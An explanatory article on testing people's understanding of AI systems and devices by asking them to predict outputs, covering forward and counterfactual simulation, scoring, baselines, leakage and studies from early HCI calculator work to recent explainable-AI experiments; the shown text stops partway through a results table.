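# Testing what people understand of an AI system by asking them to predict its outputs

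## What a prediction test asks and what it is meant to measure

A prediction test assesses how well a person understands an AI system. The tester gives the person an input, asks what the system will output, and compares the answer with the system's actual output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to show users why a system gave a particular output, use these tests to find out whether their explanations help people. Researchers who study what people expect of chatbots and other language models also use them.

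Suppose a bank has a classifier, a program that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Anna knows nothing about how it was built, but she has seen ten past applications and the decision on each. The five applicants who earned more than 40,000 a year got their loans and the five who earned less did not, so she concludes that the classifier decides by income. An eleventh applicant earns 52,000 and owes 9,000. Anna predicts "approve", and the classifier outputs "approve".

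The classifier actually refuses anyone whose debts exceed a third of their income, however much they earn. In the ten cases Anna saw, the low earners happened to be the people with debts above that limit. Her income threshold and the real rule agree on all eleven applicants.

The classifier is the target system, the AI system whose outputs someone has to predict. Anna's belief that it goes by income is her mental model, her internal account of how the system works, from which she derives her expectations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a guide to measuring whether explanations work, defines a mental model more loosely, as a user's understanding of the AI system. A mental model can be useful without describing any machinery. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of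 a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without knowing the thermodynamics. In that paper's account, though, a mental model must let a person work out how the system would react to a different input.

In this literature, an explanation is information about why the target system gave an output. It can be a set of weights on the form's entries, a rule, or a written rationale such as "refused because of high debt relative to income". A rationale like that would probably have prevented Anna's mistake. Simulatability is the degree to which a person can correctly predict the target system's outputs, though the word also has a second meaning.

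### Output, edit, success

Anna used forward simulation with the eleventh applicant, which means she predicted the target system's output for a new input. The tester could instead show her the same application, tell her that the classifier approved it, and ask what it would have done if the man had owed 30,000. This is counterfactual simulation, which means predicting how the target system responds to an edited version of an input whose original output is known. Anna answers "approve" because his income has not changed, but the classifier refuses him because 30,000 is more than a third of his 52,000 income.

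A person can also succeed at the counterfactual task but fail to predict the output for a new input. Suppose Ben knows only that larger debts count against an applicant. If he is told that the classifier refused a woman, he can say with confidence that it would still refuse her if she owed more, because he knows from the original output that she already fell short of the threshold for approval. He cannot say what the classifier will do with a new applicant, since he doesn't know where that threshold is.

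A tester can also ask whether the classifier will get the eleventh case right. This is success prediction, which means predicting whether the target system will answer correctly without saying what it will answer. For a loan, "correct" presumably means approving people who will repay and refusing those who will not. Anna may know that the man's employer is about to close, and so predict that the decision will turn out badly. She could well be right even if she is wrong about how the classifier works. The engineer who wrote the rule, by contrast, can predict every output and the effect of every edit, but has no special knowledge of who will repay.

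When a system has only two possible outputs, someone who knows the right answer can predict the output by predicting whether the system will be right. When there are many possible outputs, predicting that the system will fail doesn't specify which wrong answer it will give. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) therefore gave people two separate tasks with a system that answers questions about pictures. In Failure Prediction, people predicted whether the system would fail; in Knowledge Prediction, they predicted its response.

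### Two meanings of simulatability

The terms "forward simulation" and "counterfactual simulation" come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They objected that researchers called systems interpretable based on little more than a feeling that they knew it when they saw it, and they sorted evaluations into three levels. The most demanding has domain experts do a real task. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal quantity such as sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong to the middle level, where people do simplified tasks. These tasks are attractive because lay participants can do them and researchers don't need to have a particular end use in mind.

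In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, the person receives an explanation and an input and must reproduce the system's output, "regardless of the true output". In their counterfactual simulation, which differs from the task Anna did, the person receives an input, its output and an explanation, and must say what has to change for the system to give a different, desired output. If asked how to get the eleventh applicant refused, Anna would cut his income to 39,000, but the classifier would still approve him because 9,000 is less than a third of 39,000.

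Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for "related variants", and Hase and Bansal (2020) used one in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which tested five explanation methods with both kinds of task. They made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the result, because collecting creative edits from participants is hard to do at scale. The older version, in which participants find the edit themselves, is still in use. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had participants pick one attribute and move a slider as little as possible to flip the classification. This version requires participants to search for an edit that works, rather than only judge one they are given. Below, counterfactual simulation means judging a given edit unless the text says otherwise.

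Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "simulatability" for a property of the system. In his strict sense, a system is simulatable if a person can take the input and the system's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He notes that this could refer to the size of the model or to the amount of computation needed for one case. The two can differ, because a decision tree may have an enormous number of nodes and still need only a short path from root to leaf for any one case. He also argues that no family of models is automatically simulatable, since a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

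Lipton's sense of "simulatable" is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, so it limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

Anna's classifier easily passes Lipton's test because it does only one division and one comparison. She still got the edited case wrong because nobody had shown her the computation. Conversely, Popowski and colleagues point out that most people can guess how a large language model will answer when asked whether a social media post is about politics, although nobody could work through its hundreds of billions of parameters by hand. In their experiment, each of 1,250 participants looked at a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts it would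 rank higher. Some algorithms built on language models were predictable, while some that did little more than count terms were not. Popowski and colleagues argue that predictability depended on whether the algorithm follows a single familiar concept and applies it as the participant would.

The two senses are related. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a crowdsourced study from 2019, had people do simulation and "what if" tasks on decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, and reports that they took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations in the model grew. But the number of operations is at best a cause of good or bad prediction, so the two need separate names. From here on, simulatability has Hase and Bansal's sense, a person's ability to predict the system's behaviour on new inputs, by any method. It depends on the person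 as well as the system, so the same system has one simulatability for Anna after ten decisions and another for the engineer.

### The score

Write x for an input, f(x) for the target system's output and p(x) for the person's prediction. The basic score is then an ordinary accuracy:

score = (number of items where p(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of items)

If Anna predicts 20 new decisions and matches the classifier on 15, her score is 0.75. Whether the classifier's decisions were correct doesn't affect her score. If the classifier approves a man who later defaults, Anna gets a point for predicting "approve" and would get none for predicting "refuse", even though refusing him would have been the better decision.

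Counterfactual simulation uses the same formula, with the edited input x′ in place of x. The person knows x and f(x), and the tester compares the person's prediction, p(x′), with the system's output, f(x′). In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person supplies x′ and succeeds if f(x′) is the desired output. Unlike counterfactual simulation, success prediction requires the true answer, y(x). The person predicts whether the system's output is correct, and scores if they say "yes" when f(x) = y(x) or "no" when f(x) ≠ y(x).

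The equals sign is appropriate only if outputs come from a fixed set and stay the same from run to run, which is true of a loan classifier but usually not of a chatbot.

### Why researchers do not simply ask

The simplest way to learn whether Anna understands the classifier is to ask her, and she would say yes, based on eleven cases out of eleven. Hoffman and colleagues built a questionnaire for this, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which users rate their own understanding. They judged it valid after 35 practitioners had assessed its items and eight volunteers had used it to rate good and bad explanations, but even a perfectly valid scale of this kind measures only how well users feel they understand.

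People can feel that they understand an AI when they can barely predict its outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants predicted whether an AI would put a curve in Class A or Class B, with a coloured overlay marking the stretch of curve that supposedly decided the classification. Each participant belonged to one of four groups, in which the overlay covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the stretch that really did decide it. Participants in the 55 per cent group matched the AI on 52.5 per cent of curves, where guessing would give 50, yet 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how it worked. Five satisfaction items, adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale, correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings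 of an explanation predicted their accuracy. Ratings do have some value, since their correlations with accuracy rose to between 0.28 and 0.43 among participants with fully correct overlays. But they seem to be least informative when the explanation is poor, which is when a warning would be useful.

Interviews show the content of a mental model more directly, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes them as the usual way to study it. Hoffman and colleagues list four drawbacks: transcripts take a long time to analyse, the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and they may be unable to put everything they understand into words. They say prediction tasks offer a "quick window" on the mental model.

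Hoffman and colleagues did not think prediction was sufficient by itself. They wanted a confidence rating and a written justification beside each prediction, and more than one method in any study, because people who do well on one measure may do badly on another. Baer and colleagues found such a mismatch. In the group with fully correct overlays, 23 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of 20 curves, but only 12 of them could name the feature that separated the classes. The others may have understood more than they could put into words, or their scores may have overstated what they understood. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) also treats prediction questions as one of several measures, alongside factual questions and requests for a free explanation. It warns that people can answer multiple-choice questions by recognising the right answer or guessing.

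### The parts of a test

Any prediction test involves six choices, whether or not the researcher makes them deliberately. The table shows these choices for Anna and for the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

| Part | Anna's test | The experiment with curves |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 new loan applications | 20 new curves, half from each class |
| Information shown | Ten past decisions, no explanation | 20 practice curves with the AI's answer after each; an overlay on every curve |
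| Response | "Approve" or "refuse" | Class A or Class B |
| Baseline | Not yet chosen | 0.5, the score from guessing; also the group with fully correct overlays |
| Score | Share of matches with the classifier | Share of matches with the AI |
| Inference | Anna knows what the classifier goes by | Participants above chance have some grasp of the rule |

The choice of test cases alone can determine the score. If only the low earners in the test have heavy debts, as in the ten cases Anna saw, she scores 1.0. If the tester picks high earners with heavy debts, she scores zero with the same mental model. This is why Hoffman and colleagues ask for a clear rationale for the choice of cases.

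Anna's score of 0.75 also means little without a comparison. If the classifier approves 15 of the 20 applicants, a person who says "approve" every time would score the same. When the test is meant to show whether an explanation helps, the natural comparison is with people who did not get one. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) includes this comparison in its measure. It treats the person as a "Meta-predictor", someone who predicts the predictor's outputs, and divides the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by that of people who trained on the same examples without them. If those accuracies were 0.75 and 0.60, the explanation's usefulness would be 1.25.

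The hardest part of a prediction test is justifying the inference from people's scores to what they understand. Baer and colleagues wanted to conclude that anyone who beat chance had learned something about the rule, so they had to prevent people from beating it in other ways. They used artificial curves, about which nobody has prior knowledge. They hid the deciding peak or valley among random ones of similar size, so that it was hard to spot without the overlay, and they made sure that the overlay marked a place on the curve without revealing the class. This made the experiment less realistic. The answers came from a rule that the researchers had written, not from a trained AI, and the rule's answer was correct by definition. Predicting the AI was therefore the same as solving the task, so the experiment could not show whether people would notice an AI that follows a faulty rule.

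## Prediction tasks in early research on how people understand devices

Psychologists were inferring people's mental models from behaviour long before anyone did so with machine learning systems. Ehrlich recounts in *The essential role of mental models in HCI* that researchers in human-computer interaction took up the idea in the early 1980s that people form mental models of computer systems and are guided by them. Interface designers wanted to know which models their users had formed.

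A person can operate a machine without a mental model of it. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the late 1980s, gives the example of people who printed files by typing two nearly meaningless lines of commands they had memorised. The review contrasts this with a mental model, which a person can "run" in their head. Both kinds of knowledge lead to the same key presses on a routine job, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart needs a task where they lead to different key presses.

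### A control panel with and without its inner workings

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983; later published in *Cognitive Science*, 1984) used a panel with a power switch, a three-position knob, two push buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. To do this, a person had to switch on the power, turn the knob to one of two settings and press the button for that setting.

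In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants, the model group, first learned a story in which the panel controlled the weapons of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster, and from there to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The knob selected an accumulator, and the button released its energy to the phaser bank, which was the weapon. One light flashed when the weapon fired. The others showed whether the ship's power, the booster and the main accumulator were working. The secondary accumulator had no light. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz on the story before they could go on. Reading the story and taking the quiz took 19 minutes on average. The other 20 participants, the rote group, were not told the story.

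Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The model group needed an average of 194 seconds per procedure and the rote group 270. This saved the model group about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, less than the 1,141 seconds it had spent on the story. In three later tests, the last a week after training, the model group carried out a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time and the rote group 67 per cent.

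These figures show that the story helped, but not that anyone reasoned from it, since people may simply remember a procedure better when it has a plot. Kieras and Bovair built a better test into the training by deliberately making some of the procedures inefficient. For instance, participants learned to respond to a broken booster by setting the knob and pressing the button before reporting an error. But a broken booster's light stays off from the moment the power goes on, and nothing can fire without the booster, so anyone who works this out can report the error straight away.

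The table gives the results from a week after training for three situations. The average number of actions per malfunction in a second experiment is below them.

| Task | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal firing from the main accumulator, correct | 95% | 99% |
| Booster broken, correct by any route | 74% | 78% |
| Booster broken, correct by the shortcut | 32% | 72% |
| Phaser bank broken, correct | 21% | 11% |
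| Second experiment: actions per malfunction, first run | 23.1 | 9.2 |
| Second experiment: actions per malfunction, last run | 8.2 | 8.4 |

The groups performed almost equally well on the practised task, and even when the booster was broken, a count of correct outcomes would not have shown the difference between them. They differed in how often they took shortcuts. Across all situations that allowed one, the model group took it 48 per cent of the time after a week, and the rote group 16 per cent.

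The model group did only slightly better than the rote group when the phaser bank was broken. In this case, the main accumulator's light is on, but nothing fires when the participant presses the button. The accumulator works, so the fault must be in the phaser bank, and there is no point in trying the secondary accumulator. Yet 80 per cent of the model group tried it, as did 90 per cent of the rote group. The model group had passed a quiz on the facts they needed, but mostly did not use them. Kieras and Bovair attribute the error to participants having merged the malfunction procedures into a single habit of trying the accumulator they had been told to use and then always trying the other.

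Knowing the story also caused some errors. The model group failed to press the firing button more often than the rote group, because they wrongly concluded that the weapon could not fire. This mistake made up 28 per cent of the model group's 174 errors, compared with 5 per cent of the rote group's 300.

### Working the panel out unaided

In the second experiment, Kieras and Bovair taught no procedures. Ten new participants, five with the story (the model group) and five without (the rote group), thought aloud as they worked out how to make the light flash. All five in the model group began with the main accumulator, which takes at least seven actions, and they needed 7.4 on average. Four of the five in the rote group first found the procedure for the secondary accumulator, which takes five actions, but they needed 26 on average.

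The wrong moves are more informative than the totals. In the rote group, 45 per cent of button presses made no sense in terms of the story, such as pressing the main accumulator's button with the knob set to the secondary one, compared with 11 per cent in the model group. One man in the model group had a sensible reason for a move that looked like the same sort of mistake. He tried to fire before switching on the power to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, as something that stores energy might.

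Next came the malfunctions. By their last run through them the two groups needed practically the same number of actions, as the table shows, and they pressed the buttons in much the same way. A tester who arrived at that point and watched only their hands could not have said who knew the story. (With five people in each group this is thin evidence that the groups had become equal, but the gap on the first run was very large.)

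The groups' remarks still differed. People in the model group explained failures by what was happening between the booster, the accumulators and the phasers. People in the rote group named switches and lights, complained that the device was random, or suspected the experimenter of changing the rules. Some of them formed statistical hypotheses, such as that every other trial would work. This described the first run fairly well, because normal trials and malfunctions alternated. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have predicted which trials would go normally without knowing anything about the panel.

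On the later runs of this experiment, Kieras and Bovair told the rote group to say what they thought was going to happen and to report a malfunction as early as possible. But they did this to make people efficient, and they scored actions and remarks.

A scored prediction could have shown whether people misunderstood the knob, which their actions couldn't reveal. A couple of people in the model group seemed to believe that the knob sat between the booster and the accumulators, so that turning it to the main accumulator sent power there. Both accumulators actually receive power as soon as the booster does, and the knob only selects which of them feeds the weapon. Someone with the wrong belief would still fire the phasers correctly every time. An experimenter could catch the mistake by switching on the power, leaving the knob in neutral and asking whether the main accumulator's light will be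 on. The correct answer is yes, but someone with the wrong belief would be expected to say no.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only when it lets the user infer what to do. The knowledge can be shallow, and for some devices it is useless. People can make telephone calls, for example, with no idea how the exchange works. Kieras reported in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that information about the system's overall function and underlying principles was not important. He also wrote a computer simulation of a person reasoning from the device's workings, and used it to predict how long people would pause before each action, based on how much inference the action required. The recorded pauses supported the simulation, which gave researchers some evidence of reasoning even where the actions were the same.

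### What people expect of a calculator

Researchers often studied calculators because everyone could use one but few people could say what it did between key presses. In *Mental models and problem solving in using a calculator*, Halasz and Moran (1983) used a stack calculator, on which the user enters the numbers before the operation. To add 2 and 3, one types 2, Enter, 3, +. The calculator keeps its numbers in a pile, and the plus key replaces the top two with their sum.

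Halasz and Moran taught one group step-by-step procedures and gave another group an explanation of the stack as well. The explanation made little difference on routine problems but helped on novel ones. For example, when calculating (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), someone who knows about the stack can work out that the first sum, 5, will stay there while they add 4 and 5, and that pressing the multiplication key once will then multiply the two sums. Someone who has only memorised the steps for adding two numbers has no reason to expect the calculator to keep the first sum, and may write it down on paper.

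This agrees with the result from the control panel. People can solve practised problems by remembering what to do, with or without a mental model. When no memorised procedure covers a problem, they have to work out the answer, so success is better evidence that they have a model. The evidence is still indirect, because a person can also fail a novel problem through poor planning or an arithmetic mistake.

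In *Psychology of calculator languages*, Mayer and Bayman (1981) studied what people think a four-function calculator does as they press its buttons. Their method was more direct and close to modern forward simulation. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, they gave students sequences of key presses and asked them to predict the outcomes. All the students were experienced with calculators, yet their predictions varied considerably. Some expected the calculator to work out a result as soon as they pressed a number key, some after an operation key such as plus, and some only after equals.

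Suppose a tester uses the sequence 2 + 3 + 4 = and asks what the display will show along the way. The three beliefs imply these answers:

| Belief about when the calculator computes | After 2 + 3 | After the next + | After 4 | After = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a number key | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| At an operation key | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Only at the equals key | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

All three beliefs lead to a final answer of 9, so a tester who asks only for that answer can't tell which one a student holds. For the same reason, someone can use a calculator for years without discovering that they are wrong about how it works. A tester can identify students who think that only the equals key computes by asking what the display shows after the second plus, and those who think that number keys compute by asking what it shows after 2 + 3.

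Mayer and Bayman's students also differed over how the calculator evaluates a chain of arithmetic and how it responds to unusual sequences of keys. For 2 + 3 × 4, a person who expects it to work strictly from left to right should predict 20, and one who expects it to multiply first should predict 14, so a wrong prediction suggests which mistaken belief the person holds.

The review describes the models that learners form on their own as incomplete, inconsistent and unstable over time. One student concluded that the plus and equals keys did nothing, because pressing them caused no visible change in the display. Other people pressed the clear key several times when once was enough. People learning to use a simple programmable robot adopted mistaken analogies and kept them until the robot did something they had not predicted. If a person's beliefs shift from one item to the next, their predictions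 may not match any single row of a table like the one above, and the tester would be wrong to assign them to one.

The review also describes a proposed way to score such patchy knowledge. The researcher draws a network of all the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. They then draw a second network of what the user believes and compare the two. Links missing from the user's network show what the user has not learned. Such a network requires less knowledge than a full mental model, since a person can know that a key leads to a certain screen without knowing why. The method is demanding for the researcher, who needs the complete network of the real system.

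### From devices to systems that infer

Context-aware systems made that requirement harder to meet. These systems act on what their sensors detect about a person or place, often without the person entering anything. For example, a wristband can infer from pulse and pace whether its wearer is exercising. The wearer doesn't press a button to produce the output and may not know which measurements the wristband uses.

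Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested explanations for context-aware systems in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's operation, and some groups also saw automatically generated explanations. All participants then took a test of how well they understood the system. A "why" explanation gives the reason for the output that occurred; for example, a wristband reported exercise because the pulse was above a certain level. A "why not" explanation gives the reason another output did not occur. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Understanding was lower with "why not" explanations, though participants still performed adequately.

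This design resembles Kieras and Bovair's in that some people get an account of how the system works and others see only its behaviour. But Kieras and Bovair's model group learned the whole mechanism once, before touching the panel. Here each explanation covers a single output, so people have to infer the general rule from several of them, as do participants in most later experiments on explainable AI.

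Mayer and Bayman could say what a calculator would display after any sequence of keys, and why, so they could trace a wrong prediction to a wrong belief about when the calculator computes. Someone who trains a loan classifier on past decisions can also run it on any application, but usually has no short list of rules to compare with a person's beliefs. If Anna predicts "approve" and the classifier rejects the application, she may be wrong about which factor matters or where the threshold is, or she may have met an exception that nobody knew about. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the rule for their curves themselves. A calculator also gives the same answer to the same keys every time, which many language models do not.

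A tester can study Anna's understanding of the classifier as well as researchers in 1981 could study people's understanding of devices. The tester can vary income and debt across the applications, see where her predictions switch from "refuse" to "approve", and work out that her threshold is 40,000. The tester can then count how often her rule disagrees with the classifier, but cannot say what she would need to believe instead to predict it correctly.

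## Predicting the output for a new input

Suppose the bank wants to know whether written rationales would help Anna predict its classifier's decisions. It could show her ten past decisions without rationales and have her predict 20 new ones, then show her the same ten with rationales and have her predict the same 20 again. If she matches the classifier on 12 cases the first time and 15 the second, the rationales seem to have helped her predict three more cases correctly.

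In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants first studied 16 inputs, with the system's output and the correct answer for each. They then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had, without looking back at the examples. After that, they studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time. The new inputs never had explanations. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured how much the explanations helped.

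### Four precautions

Hase and Bansal tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained. This prevents leakage, in which an explanation gives away the output to be predicted and the score no longer reflects understanding. Their example uses LIME, a method that approximates the target system's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum. One of their target systems classified film reviews as positive or negative, and one review called a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". LIME gave the words "look" and "best" weights of 0.15 and 0.10, and "teenagers", "they" and "cynical" weights of −0.08, −0.12 and −0.18. Added to a baseline of 0.54, these give 0.41, which is LIME's estimate of the probability that the system calls the review positive. Anyone who sees that total can correctly predict "negative" without reading the review, even though the review was favourable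 and the system had misclassified it.

A good explanation can leak, since a good reason for an output often reveals the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that about 85 per cent of human-written explanations leak in one dataset and 97 per cent in another. It counts an explanation as leaking if a language model can predict the output from the explanation alone.

Testers first ask people to make predictions before showing them any explanations, to get a baseline. People learn a good deal from examples alone, and without the baseline a tester would attribute all of that learning to the explanations.

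Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items by correctness. Their two systems were right about 81 and 83 per cent of the time, so a participant who knew the task but nothing about the system could have scored well by always predicting the correct answer (the true-label strategy). They therefore chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind, which limits that strategy to 50 per cent accuracy.

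Lastly, participants had to answer every item. Suppose a rationale teaches Anna only that the classifier rejects applicants whose debts exceed their income. If she may skip cases, she can predict the outcome for only the two applicants this covers and score 100 per cent. Requiring her to answer all 20 shows how little the rationale has taught her about the other 18.

### What the explanations achieved

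The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal trained them in person, screened out two for low scores and excluded one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten took the test again with a different dataset and explanation method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One target system classified film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

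Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, prototype, decision boundary, or a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output whenever it applies. The prototype method shows a similar known case and the features that matter to the comparison. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips.

Participants also took a counterfactual simulation test. They knew the correct answer and the system's output for each original input, and they predicted the system's output for edited versions of it, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the edits changed the output. This time participants could see the explanation while predicting, but it explained an output they already knew.

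The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first two results columns combine both tests for each dataset, and the last two combine both datasets for each test, so every response counts once in each pair of columns.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
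| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two gains are statistically significant: 11.25 points for LIME on income records and 9.5 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test. No method produced a significant gain in the forward test alone. With 20 comparisons, about one significant result would be expected by chance even if none of the explanations had any effect, so neither gain is secure. The prototype gain may also not be comparable with the other results, because prototype explanations come from a separate network that classifies by comparing cases, and those participants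 were apparently predicting a different system from everyone else.

The study doesn't show that the other explanations are useless either. The intervals are so wide that the combined explanations could have lowered participants' scores on film reviews by seven points or raised them by 15. Hase and Bansal urge caution for this reason.

Some explanations fail because they don't apply to the new input. One review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave the presence of that word as its rule for the positive output. The edited version had "teary" instead, so the rule couldn't help participants predict the new output, which was negative. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after participants saw explanations.

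Participants also rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its output. On income records, the combined explanations got the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, where Hase and Bansal could compare ratings with answers, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on income records. These ranges do not rule out a modest link between ratings and accuracy.

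The fixed order of the rounds is a weakness. Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, and nobody did both rounds without explanations, so an improvement could come from studying the 16 examples twice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* raises this objection, and also objects that showing people the correct answers can bias them. Practice probably didn't inflate the forward scores much, since the five changes in that test average almost zero, but fatigue may have cancelled out a practice effect.

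### Explanations on view during the test

Hase and Bansal criticised three earlier studies for testing people on the same items that came with explanations. One was *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, in which 280 online workers predicted how a system would answer questions about pictures. Each worker had one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers saw heatmaps of the regions the system relied on. Others saw a bar chart of its confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers shown.

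Feedback helped these workers far more than explanations did. Those who were shown the system's answer after each training picture later predicted its exact answer 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for those who got no feedback. The system had 1,000 possible answers, and always choosing its most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4 per cent. Workers learned, for instance, that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time. Feedback also raised accuracy by 13 points, from 62.7 per cent, in the easier task of predicting only whether the system would be right.

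Explanations made no significant difference in either task, whether Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed them in training, in the test or in both. Leakage can't explain this, because it would have raised the scores. It seems more likely that the explanations contained too little information. The researchers trained a small network to predict failures from the five confidence values alone, and it reached 61.4 per cent accuracy, barely better than the 58.3 per cent from always predicting success. A network given the confidence values for all 1,000 answers reached 81 per cent.

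Hase and Bansal's claim to be the first to include this kind of baseline seems too strong, because the workers who had feedback but no explanations were also one. Their criticism of the test items is fair for most versions of the experiment, but not for the one that showed explanations only in training.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports much larger benefits, but only for some systems. Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of image classifiers and, after screening, analysed responses from about 240 for each of three datasets. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven others. Six groups saw heatmaps from six explanation methods during training, and a baseline group saw none. A control group saw heatmaps that marked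 visually striking regions and were unrelated to the classifier, in case any heatmap made people more attentive. Nobody saw heatmaps of the test images, but participants could look back at the training examples, so they had less to remember.

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves using only the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. For the dogs and foxes, the classifier had misclassified half of the images shown, so knowing the animals did not help people predict the outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three tests for the baseline, the control and three of the six methods.

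| Heatmaps in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Across the three tests combined, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a third method beat the baseline significantly for huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and another method beat it significantly for leaves, though the benefit there was smaller overall and greatest in the first test. No method helped with foxes.

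Colin and colleagues examined three properties of the heatmaps to explain the failure with foxes. Faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap marks the pixels that drive the output, did not explain it, and on the other two datasets some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The heatmaps' complexity did not explain it either. The third property was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The more similar they looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the relationship was strong.

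This makes sense because a heatmap shows which part of an image affects the classifier's output, but not which feature of that part matters. People can easily guess that snow matters if the heatmap covers the snow behind a husky, but if it covers a fox's ear, they still don't know whether the classifier responds to the ear's length, colour or outline. Similarly, a heatmap over Anna's application form could show her that the debt entry matters, but not that the limit is a third of income.

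However, three datasets are too few to settle the matter. The fox classifier was wrong on half of the chosen images, and it may have had no rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 examples, whatever the heatmaps showed.

The experiment by Baer and colleagues, which used artificial curves, suggests that similarity is not the only obstacle. Participants only had to learn that a peak in the marked stretch meant one class and a valley the other, yet the group with fully correct overlays averaged 69 per cent. Some participants in that group did very well, while others stayed near 50 per cent. The average fell to 62.5 per cent when the overlay covered 85 per cent of the right stretch, though this drop could be due to chance, and to 54.4 per cent when it covered 70 per cent. Since every group had an overlay, the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without one.

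### With and without the explanation in 2026

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested the same people with explanations shown and hidden. Their 335 online participants predicted the outputs of classifiers for income, forest type and wine quality from five attributes. One group saw importance bars, which show how much each attribute mattered. Another saw attribution bars, which also show the class each attribute favoured. A third group saw no explanations. All participants trained on ten cases with feedback in each of two sessions. The groups with explanations then predicted 18 cases with the bars and 18 without. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

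| Explanation in training | At test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Importance | Hidden | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| Attribution | Hidden | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Importance | On view | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
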